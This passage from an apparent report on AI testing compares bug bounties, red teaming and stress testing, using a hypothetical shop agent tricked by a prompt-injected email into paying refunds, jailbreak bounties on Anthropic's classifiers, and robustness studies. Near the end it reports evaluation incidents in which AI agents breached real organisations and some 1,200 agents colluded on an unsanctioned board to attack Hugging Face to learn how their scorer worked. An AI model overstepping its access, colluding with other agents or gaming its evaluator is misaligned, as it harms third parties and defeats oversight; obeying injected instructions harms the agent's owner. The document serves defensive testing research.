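They also warn that average miss rates for broad classes of fault make repetition look better than it is, because averages hide the differences between faults within a class. In their example, half of the faults in a new program involve a certain kind of track label. Based on average miss rates for two broad classes, two tests would miss 19.2% of the faults, and a check plus a test would miss 19.4%. Reweighting the individual faults in the same way gives about 23.4% for two tests and 19.5% for the mixture, so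 the advantage of repetition disappears. Comparisons of AI testing methods that use broad classes such as "jailbreaks" risk the same error.

The experiment covered only 16 faults, and no student did both jobs, so the figures for pairs depend on the model being right. The experiment's main strength is that the researchers knew how many faults there were.

### Four techniques on one medical records system

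Nobody has that information about real software, but it is still possible to run several techniques on the same system and compare their findings. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, did this with OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code. They used four techniques:

- Systematic manual testing followed 131 written test cases based on a security standard.
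- Exploratory manual testing let 62 students look for flaws however they liked for three hours each, much as bounty hunters do.
- Dynamic scanning used two tools that send malformed inputs to the running system.
- Static analysis used two tools that search the source code for suspicious patterns.

The researchers then removed false alarms and duplicates. The hourly rates below come from student teams, who reported their own hours and used the tools only on parts of the system.

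| Technique | Vulnerabilities | More severe | Found by no other technique | Found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic manual testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Dynamic scanning | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |
| Static analysis | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |

Only 30 of the 1,033 different vulnerabilities were found by more than one of the four techniques. Static analysis found 823, including just one of the 211 that the other three found. This is probably because static analysis and hands-on testing find different kinds of flaw. If static analysis were equally likely to find any vulnerability, finding one in 211 would imply a total of about 174,000, which is far less likely.

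However, some of the gap comes from differences in counting. The static tools listed 233 separate functions that could let a malicious web page send requests in a logged-in user's name, while the dynamic tools reported the missing protection against this attack as a single vulnerability. Counting each function separately inflates the static total for a similar weakness. Exploratory testing found more of the severe vulnerabilities than static analysis did.

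Two tools of the same kind can also complement each other. The two static tools shared only 10 findings. One found 58 injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into a data field, and the other found none.

For a team that already uses the other techniques, the more useful measure is new findings per hour. Only 11 of the 37 vulnerabilities from systematic testing were missed by the other techniques, which cuts its rate from 0.69 to about 0.2 an hour. Dynamic scanning, the slowest technique overall, drops from 0.55 to about 0.3, so it would add slightly more per hour than systematic testing. These figures are rough because they combine the researchers' findings with the students' hours. Systematic testing found vulnerabilities in nine of the ten categories on OWASP's list of web application risks, compared with seven for each of the other techniques.

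### When another method costs too much

Elder and colleagues conclude that an organisation that wants to find every vulnerability needs as many techniques as its resources allow. Resources matter because each added method reduces the number of missed vulnerabilities but also raises false alarms. One of their dynamic scanners raised 2,862 alerts, of which 2,597 were false. It found 13 vulnerabilities, including only four that every other tool and technique missed. If each alert took five minutes to check, checking them all would take about 240 hours, or 60 hours for each of those four.

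In practice it should take less. One rule in the scanner accounted for 2,484 of the false alarms, and the alerts from each rule were either all true or all false. A reviewer who checked a few alerts per rule could have dismissed most of the false alarms quickly. The other dynamic scanner raised 28 false alarms in 550 alerts, and the two static tools raised 20 in 962, so the choice of tool can matter more than the choice of technique.

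Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022) say in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code* that dynamic testing produces no false alarms, because every program failure it observes reflects a real weakness. That holds for a tool that reports crashes, but a web scanner has to infer vulnerabilities from the system's responses and can be wrong. AI tests differ in the same way. If a test email makes the shop's agent pay a refund, the payment record proves it, but when a second model grades an answer as harmful, someone may have to check the grade.

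When two methods complement each other, it is better for a company to try to reproduce each finding separately than to save time by acting only on flaws that both methods report. In the example with opposite weaknesses, the two methods together find 91% of the flaws, but only 9% are found by both. Acting only on that 9% would throw away most of what the second method was supposed to add.

Methods may also compete for the same reviewers. Wang and colleagues note that most reports to Google's bounty don't lead to any product bug. If a scanner that raises many false alarms sends its alerts to the people who sort such reports, the company could fix fewer flaws than before. Elder (2024) found that practitioners often settle for fewer techniques even though more could improve the results. That is sensible if they lack the staff to check the extra findings.

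### How far this applies to AI systems

AI flaws also vary greatly in difficulty, which makes repetition inefficient. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analysed a ten-day contest in which people attacked AI systems through 11 challenges. Of the 217 active players, 213 solved the easiest challenge and 74 the hardest. The paper describes red teaming, contests and bug bounties as complementary, which is plausible, but its data come only from the contest, so they can't show how much the three methods overlap.

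Unlike flaws in ordinary software, many AI flaws appear only some of the time, so repeating a test is much more useful than it is with a scanner that always gives the same output. Unequal repetition can also make two methods look more different than they are. If a red team finds such a flaw and bounty hunters don't, the red team may just have tried more often, so a fair comparison would give both the same number of attempts.

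The model of Littlewood and colleagues also assumes that engineers remove every flaw that anyone finds, but retraining an AI model or adding a filter may only make the bad behaviour rarer. Suppose every flaw does equal harm and each repair removes half of that flaw's harm. The two methods with opposite weaknesses would then leave 54.5% of the total harm instead of 9%, and the two with the same weaknesses would leave 70.5% instead of 41%. The first pair's advantage would shrink from 32 percentage points to 16. When a company can't repair the flaws it already knows about, more testing mostly helps it decide whether to launch the product or restrict what it can do.

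For AI products, it is fairly realistic that at least one of two methods will be useless against any given flaw, although Littlewood and colleagues dismiss this extreme case as having no practical relevance. A scan of the model file can't reveal that refunds depend on postcodes, and a bounty hunter typing into the chat window has almost no chance of finding malicious code hidden in the file. Two such methods produce no duplicate findings, but neither provides a backup for the other. If the scan misses the code, no number of chat tests is likely to find it, so the shop needs to know how often the scanner misses malicious code.

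## Red teaming before and after release

The shop's analysts gave the refund email to a red team, a group that spends a limited time attacking the system as an adversary or someone misusing it would. Its members can be employees or hired outsiders, and they agree with the system's owner in advance on what to attack and how far to go.

A company pays a red team for its time, while a bug bounty pays only for results, so red teamers can spend a week on an attack that may fail. The company also knows who its red teamers are, while most bounty participants are strangers, so it can more easily give the red team access before launch and show them things that customers never see.

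Red teaming resembles penetration testing, but penetration testers usually look for as many exploitable flaws as they can within an agreed part of a network or application. A red team starts from an adversary and a goal, such as a fraudster who wants a refund, and takes whatever route that adversary would probably take. Sinha and colleagues define red teaming by this imitation of an adversary. Companies use the term more loosely. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that companies' approaches range from security assessments with penetration testing to exercises that target only the generative AI features.

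A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers. It makes models easy to compare, but it measures only harms that someone has already defined. No general benchmark includes the shop's refund tool.

Red teaming also overlaps with bounties. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) includes public challenges with prizes among the settings for red teaming, and Anthropic calls its jailbreak bounty red teaming. So when a company announces that it has red teamed a product, it is worth asking who did the testing, what access they had and how long they spent.

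### An engagement step by step

Red teaming starts with an objective. Ahmad and colleagues suggest pairing each area of testing with questions about who could harm whom, and how. The shop's hypothesis might be that a stranger with only an email address can make the agent pay a refund the shop doesn't owe. The objective also determines who should be on the team. OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences and cybersecurity when it tested GPT-4, and misinformation and bias when it tested its image generator DALL-E 3. The shop would want somebody who knows prompt injection and somebody who has dealt with refund fraud.

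The shop then decides what access to give the team. Testing a model before its developer adds safeguards can show what the model is capable of, but the findings may be out of date by launch. Testing the live product gives the most realistic results, but users can run into the same flaws in the meantime. The shop could give the team a copy of the finished assistant a month before launch, with a test account, invented orders, a list of the assistant's tools and permissions, and a log of every action it takes.

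Next, the two sides write rules of engagement, which, according to Sinha and colleagues, set the scope, threat model, legal protections, prohibited actions and timetable for disclosing findings. The shop's rules might ban real payments and require the team to stop if it finds a real customer's data. AI red teams seem to neglect this stage. In a review that Sinha and colleagues cite, none of the 99 papers on AI red teaming reported any pre-engagement work, scanning or vulnerability analysis. Research papers may leave out these steps even when teams carry them out, so actual practice is probably better than this suggests.

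The team already knows where to probe from the list of permissions, which shows that the same agent reads email from anyone and can pay out money. If 2% of malicious emails work, as in the threat model, a team that sends 200 of them to the test copy has about a 98% chance of getting at least one refund and can expect about four. With a script, the team can do this in an afternoon, and the log shows which email led to each payment.

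The team writes up each finding and rates its severity. OpenAI usually asks its testers for the prompt and response, the category of harm, a risk level, and notes on how they chose that level. If a flaw works only some of the time, the report should also give the success rate. The threat model's estimate of $19,200 a year is based on a rate of only four refunds per 200 emails, and fraudsters would presumably send more emails once they noticed that some worked.

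At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams develop the fixes. At the shop, retraining the model or filtering its email might only make the attack rarer. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model that reads untrusted input can produce any output. On that assumption, the shop would do better to have a person approve any refund that starts with an email, or to remove the agent's permission to issue refunds.

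Finally, the team tests the repaired system. OpenAI, for example, tested its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated attacks. A successful retest can be less reassuring than it looks. If the shop adds a filter and none of 200 emails gets through, the true success rate could still be as high as 1.5% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which is barely better than 2%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 failed emails, and fraudsters would write different emails anyway. It is much easier to check that the agent no longer has permission to pay.

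### Why a crowd would find the refund email later

Bounty hunters could also find this flaw, but they don't have the list of permissions, so they may not realise that the agent they are chatting with also reads email and pays refunds. If 100 of them test the shop in its first month, and five think to try email and send ten messages each, there is about a 64% chance that at least one message produces a refund.

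The successful hunter then has to convince a triager, which is hard because another ten emails would all fail about 82% of the time. Even if the triager believed the report, a rule like OpenAI's 50% threshold would put it out of scope. Some hunters will also hesitate to request money that the shop doesn't owe them, since this looks a lot like fraud. Actual fraudsters have had the same month to experiment, because the shop is already open.

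A crowd does have an advantage in finding unusually skilled people. In the contest that Bozdemir and colleagues analysed, only a minority of players solved the hardest task, and all but one of them had also solved at least nine of the other ten. An open contest lets such people identify themselves, so a company doesn't have to guess who they are, as it does when it hires a small team.

### What Microsoft and OpenAI found

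Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. By October 2024, the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 generative AI products, ranging from standalone models to assistants connected to tools and databases. In 2021 the team concentrated on application security, but it later increasingly looked for harmful content as well.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple attacks written by hand often work as well as, and sometimes better than, attacks that require calculations on the model's internals. They recommend attacking the whole system. In one operation, the team combined weaknesses in several parts of an application to obtain private user data. In another, it found that an outdated video-processing component could let an attacker reach internal resources, a familiar type of software flaw that a team testing only the model would have missed.

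Some of the team's tests don't involve an adversary. Testers played users in distress to see how a chatbot responded. They also checked an image generator for gender bias by sending each prompt 50 times and labelling the people in the pictures by hand. A similar check could reveal the shop's postcode bias if somebody thought to look for it, although a slight bias would take far more than 50 decisions to detect. Automated graders struggle with specialised subjects such as medicine, so the team relied on experts in several operations. The team's five published case studies illustrate the range of its work, but they can't show how often it misses something.

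OpenAI has used external red teams since it launched DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers noticed GPT-4o sometimes imitated the user's voice in spoken conversations, a problem that would have been hard to plan for. OpenAI then developed safeguards and a test that detects departures from the approved voices.

Findings can also become benchmarks. After testers found gaps in DALL-E 3's handling of misinformation and self-harm, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts based on theirs and built an automated test from the results. Such a test is cheap to repeat, which helps justify the cost of the original work.

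Ahmad and colleagues list that cost among several drawbacks. Disturbing material can harm the testers, and a leaked jailbreak can help the people the testing was meant to stop. Testers may also gain an unfair advantage in research or business from seeing a model early. As models become more expert, fewer people can judge whether an answer is dangerous.

Red team findings also go out of date because developers keep changing their products after launch. A new tool or model update can reopen a flaw that the red team had already checked, so a company needs to repeat at least part of the exercise after release. *Organization Matters* (2025), which draws on interviews with 15 red teamers, reports that red teaming often happens just before release, when the findings can no longer influence the early design.

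### Human and automated attackers

In automated red teaming, software writes the attacks, sends them and grades the responses, usually with the help of another AI model. Microsoft's team built a free toolkit for this called PyRIT. It lets the team cover more kinds of attack and repeat each one often enough to estimate how likely it is to work.

The clearest cost figures come from tests on computer networks, so they only roughly indicate what it costs to attack an AI product. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) describes AI agents attacking a deliberately vulnerable practice network. Claude Opus 4.8, using a framework that organised its work, produced 31 confirmed findings for $112, or $3.63 each. Without the framework, it produced 18 at $8.26 each.

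The researchers estimate that a junior human tester would need 8 to 16 hours to do the same testing and would charge $1,200 to $2,400, about 10 to 21 times as much. They call this comparison illustrative because a human also offers judgement and advice on repairs, and because software does better in a lab designed to be vulnerable.

On a real network, the difference was smaller. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) compared human professionals with two versions of an AI agent called ARTEMIS. The two versions found similar numbers of vulnerabilities, but one cost $18 an hour and the other $59. The average American penetration tester earns about $125,000 a year, or roughly $60 an hour, so only the cheaper version offered a large saving. ARTEMIS could pursue several leads at once, but the best humans were more likely to build on what they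 found. In one product, ARTEMIS reported a flaw and moved on, missing a more serious one.

Red teaming can produce a long list of findings that covers few types of attack. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) tested an AI agent with tools, like the shop's. One elaborate automated attacker produced 26 findings in three minutes, but only five were real attacks, all of the same type. Three simpler attackers ran for a minute each and produced seven findings, including three real attacks of two types. For a manual red team, the paper gives 10 to 20 findings and one or two real attacks over hours or days, which looks more like a rule of thumb than a measurement. These numbers are too small to rank the approaches, but they suggest running several different attackers rather than one for longer.

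Automation is most useful when a test needs many repetitions. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 automated penetration tests of a single target. The most reliable model, Gemini Flash-Lite, fully exploited the target in 85% of its runs. The paper puts the cost at roughly $0.30 to $0.60 per run, so 100 runs would cost no more than about $60. With that many runs, a company could report a success rate of 85%, give or take seven percentage points, while a single test would show only whether the attack worked that time.

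Novelty is harder to measure. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores it by how far an attack differs from known examples and public benchmarks. This score can identify an unfamiliar attack, but the system's coverage score still counts how many of six predefined threat categories it reaches. A program that searches within such a list would be unlikely to find something like GPT-4o's voice imitation, which a person can recognise as wrong without having a category for it.

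Comparisons of success rates can also easily mislead. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that human attackers range from experts to beginners who submit the same thing repeatedly, so the average human success rate is a poor guide to how often a skilled adversary would succeed. Automated attackers may make orders of magnitude more attempts, at a different cost per attempt. Cost per confirmed flaw is a fairer measure, as long as the flaws are similarly severe.

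Practitioners were still cautious about automated red teaming in 2025. Of the 15 red teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters*, 11 had high expectations of automated tools but did not rely on the ones available. The models used to generate attacks have improved a lot since then, so more red teamers may rely on automated tools now.

### One safeguard under a bounty and under government red teams

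Both bounty hunters and commissioned red teams have attacked Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the filters on its models' inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a private bounty on an early version. Anthropic chose 405 people from 800 applicants and gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safeguards, and a universal jailbreak had to work on all ten questions.

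No tester succeeded. One report seemed to show a success, but the cause was an error in how Anthropic had deployed the filters. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a week-long public demo that the company opened in February 2025, with eight levels that each posed a question about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did after that.

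Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) covers about a year of work by government red teams from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), before and after model releases.

| | Private bounty | Public demo | Government red teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 405 invited, 183 active | 339 | No figure |
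| Effort | About 4,720 hours over two months | About 3,700 hours over seven days | No figure |
| Access | Filtered model, description of the system, limited feedback | Filtered model, automatic grading | Versions with and without safeguards, internal documents, the filters' scores |
| Findings | 113 reports, no universal jailbreak, one deployment error | Four passed all levels, one with a universal jailbreak | Several universal jailbreaks and other weaknesses, no total |

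Successful attackers mostly disguised what they were asking for. Anthropic paid out $95,000 in the private bounty and $55,000 in the demo.

The government teams seem to have found the most serious weaknesses, and Anthropic attributes much of their success to their access. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to the filters, using the filters' scores to tell whether they were getting closer. They also built an automated system that turned a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. One of their discoveries led Anthropic to restructure the safeguard instead of patching it.

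Anthropic doesn't say how many hours the government teams worked, so we can't tell which approach found more per hour. The filters also changed between tests. The version in the private bounty refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which made it harder to break but impractical to use.

The private bounty found no universal jailbreak, but that could have been chance. At the demo's rate of one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, the bounty's estimated 4,720 hours of work (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) would produce none about 28% of the time. Anthropic would also have reported no successes in the demo if it had closed it after five days.

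Still, a private bounty gives an estimate of how hard people tried, which the shop's open bounty doesn't. Sharma and colleagues counted participants as active only if they had sent at least 15 queries and the filters had blocked them at least three times. For a later version of the filters, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) counts queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, since others might have joined the programme for another purpose.

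Testing of OpenAI's biology safeguards shows a similar difference in access. In the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, vetted participants looked for a single prompt that would get answers to five questions from a clean chat without triggering moderation. By contrast, OpenAI gave UK AISI's team unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some safeguards during testing so that the team could examine others separately. A bounty participant has to get past every safeguard at once, so neither the participant nor OpenAI learns about a weakness in one safeguard if another blocks the attack.

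Anthropic concludes that public bounties produce many varied reports, while expert teams find complex attacks that require deep technical knowledge. The results fit this conclusion, but measuring how well the two methods complement each other would require a list of the flaws each group found.

### Results that depend on the instructions

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues argued that AI red teaming lacked structure and standards, and proposed a set of questions for organisers to answer and document. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference the instructions alone can make.

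The researchers first reviewed 228 red teaming exercises and methods. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and the time allowed from 30 minutes to two weeks. The researchers then took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same AI attacker used each version to launch 100 attacks on each of five models, or 22,500 attacks in all.

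Very broad and very specific descriptions of the harm both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Short and long instructions did better than medium ones. Success rates were higher when instructions included examples and lower when they defined the harm. The result for level of detail is the most convincing, because the researchers varied it directly. Length, examples and definitions were features of the five original texts, so other differences between those texts could explain part of their apparent effect. Another limitation is that the attacker was an AI model following instructions written for people, although the patterns held when the researchers used a frontier model.

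If instructions matter this much, a company can unintentionally get a reassuring result just by wording them badly. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results, or at least describing them along 13 dimensions such as length, expertise and time limits. Sinha and colleagues propose dividing duties between the host and the red team, an approach borrowed from cybersecurity. Both proposals would make exercises easier to compare, but they don't establish how much testing is enough.

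Even a well-documented exercise is hard to repeat with people, because a second team would have different ideas and the first team would already know what had worked. A red team also can't show that a system has no flaws, since a negative result covers only the attacks the team tried. The shop's team would probably find the refund email and, with a second test account, the access to other customers' chats. But it has almost no chance of guessing the trigger phrase, and it won't find the code in the model file unless the shop asks it to look there.

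### When a test reaches real systems

Red teaming can cause harm, especially when an AI agent carries out the attacks. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, the incidents happened during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, and a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

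Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during another cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack's main purpose seemed to be to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked.

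OpenAI later paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in August. In a post on 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It also planned an independent review with METR. These pauses limited the immediate danger, but a company that resumes testing still needs isolation that works when an agent looks for a way out.

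The shop's test is much smaller, but if it is set up carelessly, it could still pay real refunds or email real customers. The test copy should have its own passwords, a payment system that moves no money and no route to the internet. Before starting an automated attacker, the shop should try to email an outside address from the test copy and check that the message never arrives.

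## Robustness and stress testing

Stress testing measures how often, and how badly, a system fails as conditions move away from normal. Testers change one condition at a time, such as the number of spelling mistakes in a message, and count the failures at each level. One undeserved refund was enough for the red team to show that the shop had a problem, but every assistant gives some wrong answers to honest customers, so the shop needs to know how many.

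Stress testing measures a failure rate, so testers have to choose inputs by a fixed rule and count successes as well as failures. A red teamer who finds a weak spot will keep probing it, which is a good way to find a damaging failure but would make the failure rate look far too high.

Some stress tests cover natural variation from honest users and a changing world, including typing errors, dialects, long conversations, and new data such as a product launched after the model's training. Others look for the worst case among small changes to an input, such as an alteration to a photograph that no person would notice but that makes a classifier mislabel it. A third kind tests the system under operational strain, meaning heavy load, slow networks and failing tools.

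Worst-case testing resembles red teaming, since an attacker might search for the same change to an input. But the stress tester decides in advance which changes are allowed, and reports the share of inputs for which none of them makes the model fail.

### Accuracy, worst-case accuracy and consistency

The simplest measure of robustness is accuracy under each condition. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides accuracy under altered conditions by accuracy under normal ones and caps the result at 1. An agent that drops from 90% to 81% and one that drops from 20% to 18% both score 0.9, so the ratio is only useful alongside the accuracy under normal conditions.

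Worst-case accuracy is stricter than average accuracy because it counts a question as correct only if the system answers it correctly under every permitted change. Suppose an assistant gets 90% of questions right in each of three spellings. If it misses the same questions each time, its worst-case accuracy is also 90%, but if it misses different questions each time, with no overlap, its worst-case accuracy is 70%.

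Consistency is whether a system succeeds repeatedly on the same task under the same conditions. If a system has a 90% chance of succeeding on each task and trials are independent, the probability of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or about 0.43. A system that always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth also averages 90%, but it has a 90% chance of succeeding eight times in a row on a randomly chosen task. The second system is easier to manage because its operator can find the tasks it fails and give them to a person.

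Rabanser and colleagues measure an agent's consistency by running each task several times, taking the success rate p, and averaging (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task the agent completes half the time scores 0, and one it completes 90% of the time scores 0.64. A task it always fails scores 1, the same as one it always completes, so an agent that fails every task gets a perfect consistency score.

### What a certified guarantee proves

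A search for the most damaging change to an input can miss it. For some classifiers, a mathematical proof can rule out the possibility that a damaging change was missed. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) shows how to get such a proof for image classifiers of any size.

They build a new classifier around the old one. Given a picture, it makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, runs the original classifier on all of them, and returns the most common label. Suppose the top label comes up with probability at least p_A, and every other label with probability at most p_B. Then no change to the picture smaller than R can alter the new classifier's answer, where:

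R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. R is a distance, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, which range from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. The proof works because a small change to the picture shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so a label with a large majority among the copies keeps that majority.

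On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the method gave both a correct label and a proof covering a radius of 0.5 for 49% of photographs. This share, called certified accuracy, fell to 12% at a radius of 3. Certifying the larger radius required more noise, which reduced ordinary accuracy from 67% to 44%. These figures are from 2019, and later methods may well do better.

The proof covers only changes within the stated distance. Brightening every value in a 224-by-224 colour photograph by 8 steps out of 255 is hardly visible, but it amounts to a distance of about 12, four times the largest of those radii. The smoothed classifier might still get the brightened photograph right, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the formula can't be improved without knowing more about the classifier, since for any change larger than R, some classifier with the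 same two probabilities would give a different answer.

The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier, not the original one. It holds only with a chosen level of confidence, because the probabilities are estimated by sampling. A wrong answer can also be certified, because the guarantee ensures only that the answer won't change.

Text has no equally natural measure of distance. The shop could define a set of changes, such as replacing one letter, and test them all. A 60-letter message has 1,500 versions with one letter replaced, but about 1.1 million with two. Even a perfect result would apply only to that message, and wouldn't cover other changes such as missing words or dialect.

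### The shop's misspelt messages

The shop therefore has to settle for an estimate. It could take 1,000 past questions with known answers and ask the assistant each one twice, once spelt correctly and once with realistic typing errors. Suppose the assistant fails on 4% of the correctly spelt versions and 8% of the misspelt ones. The difference of four percentage points would have a margin of error of about two points, or less if the assistant tends to fail on both versions of the same questions.

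Test results depend on which errors are introduced. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) tested six models on seven types of task in French, with a mild and a strong version of each alteration. Stronger alterations consistently reduced accuracy, and keyboard typos reduced it most at the strong setting. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their probability estimates were not consistently more reliable. A shop that planned to pass uncertain cases to a person would need to test the model's confidence as well as its answers.

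A test run without failures only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If 300 independent tests all succeed, the 95% upper bound is about 1%, which still allows 10,000 failures in a million conversations. The bound also assumes that the test messages resemble what customers send. If one script wrote all 300 by swapping neighbouring letters, the results are weak evidence of how the system handles customers who spell words as they sound.

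A bounty would almost certainly reject this flaw as an ordinary error. As with the biased screening of job applications, no single wrong answer proves it. The flaw is the gap between error rates of 4% and 8%, which takes hundreds of paired questions to establish. A hunter who did that work would still be reporting false answers, and most bounty policies that mention false answers exclude them. Yet if 200,000 of a million messages contain typing errors, the gap produces 8,000 extra wrong answers.

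### Long conversations

Long conversations are harder to test fairly because people tend to have them about complicated problems. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) avoided this by keeping the task the same. They split each of 600 instructions, covering six kinds of task such as writing code and summarising documents, into pieces. A small language model then played the user, revealing at most one piece per message. They tested fifteen models, with ten attempts at each instruction, for more than 200,000 conversations in all.

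When models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, their performance was 39% lower on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. In a control condition, the models got all the pieces in a single message and kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The 90th-percentile score for an instruction fell by only 16%, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles rose by 112%.

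The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full answer too early and then rely on it too heavily. In a smaller experiment with two of the models, two messages were enough to cause the problem. The shop's long conversations may therefore fail because customers supply information bit by bit, and limiting the length of conversations would not fix that. Repeating all the user's earlier messages at every turn helped a little, raising GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks from 59.1 to 65.3, compared with 93.0 when it received the full instruction at once.

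Newer models may lose less performance over a conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a similar loss in systems that look up documents before they answer, but at least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used real patients' questions, GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on follow-ups. Follow-up questions may be harder, so this is weaker evidence about the effect of conversation than the controlled experiment, but it is closer to how people would use a product.

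### Agents with bad information and failing tools

The shop's agent also relies on the refund policy, notes from earlier chats and descriptions of its tools, any of which can be wrong. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) deliberately altered one of four sources of information at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier, or the tool descriptions. Each change removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or inserted an error, which made 12 combinations of source and change.

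Ten models attempted 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, once unaltered and once with each combination. APEX-Agents tests professional work in banking, consulting and law, while Toolathlon tests long tasks that use several software applications. A separate model checked that each altered task could still be solved, if necessary by asking the user for the missing fact. The table shows scores out of 100 for four of the models.

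| Model | APEX-Agents, unaltered | APEX-Agents, altered | Toolathlon, unaltered | Toolathlon, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 34.0 | 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 32.0 | 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 28.0 | 21.4 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 | 55.0 | 25.0 | 18.4 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the unaltered version of APEX-Agents but lost almost half of it when the benchmark was altered, so a company choosing by ordinary benchmark score would have picked one of the most fragile models. The smaller drops are less certain because a single task is worth four points of the unaltered score.

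Subtle errors in the tool descriptions did more damage than obvious ones. For one model, Hunyuan-3-High, a false description of a tool lowered success by 21 percentage points, while removing a tool or adding a fake one lowered it by about five. This is probably because calling a missing tool produces an error the agent can react to, while a tool with a false description still runs. The comparison is rough because each figure comes from only about 20 cases and the tasks differed.

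Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after succeeding at the original. The agent expressed no doubt about any value or answer in 27 of them, and it never raised the possibility that its instructions or data were wrong in any of the 30. The shop's agent might likewise follow an outdated refund policy without questioning it. Because the researchers read only failures, they can't tell whether agents that express doubt recover more often.

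Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks, one of which simulated customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded it in five ways, changed the format of the tools' replies, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many did worse when the request was reworded. Repeated runs of the same task often ended differently, even with recent models. In the customer service tasks, the most common rule violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

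The good results with failing tools may be partly due to the faults being mild or isolated. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) combines rewording and repeated runs with timeouts, rate limits and partial replies to capture how these stresses interact.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) examines tools that carry out an action but then return an error. If the shop's payment service pays a refund and then times out, the agent may pay it again, which could be expensive. The paper's remedy is a small program that checks whether the first attempt worked before the agent retries. This made agents more reliable without changing the model. Bounty hunters would rarely find this flaw because they can't make the payment service time out, but the shop can do so in its test copy.

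### A stress test of medical advice

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public, including how urgently to see a doctor. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 30 medical scenarios, each written with and without test results (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They ran each of the 60 descriptions in 16 versions, varying the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. Three physicians independently set the correct level of urgency.

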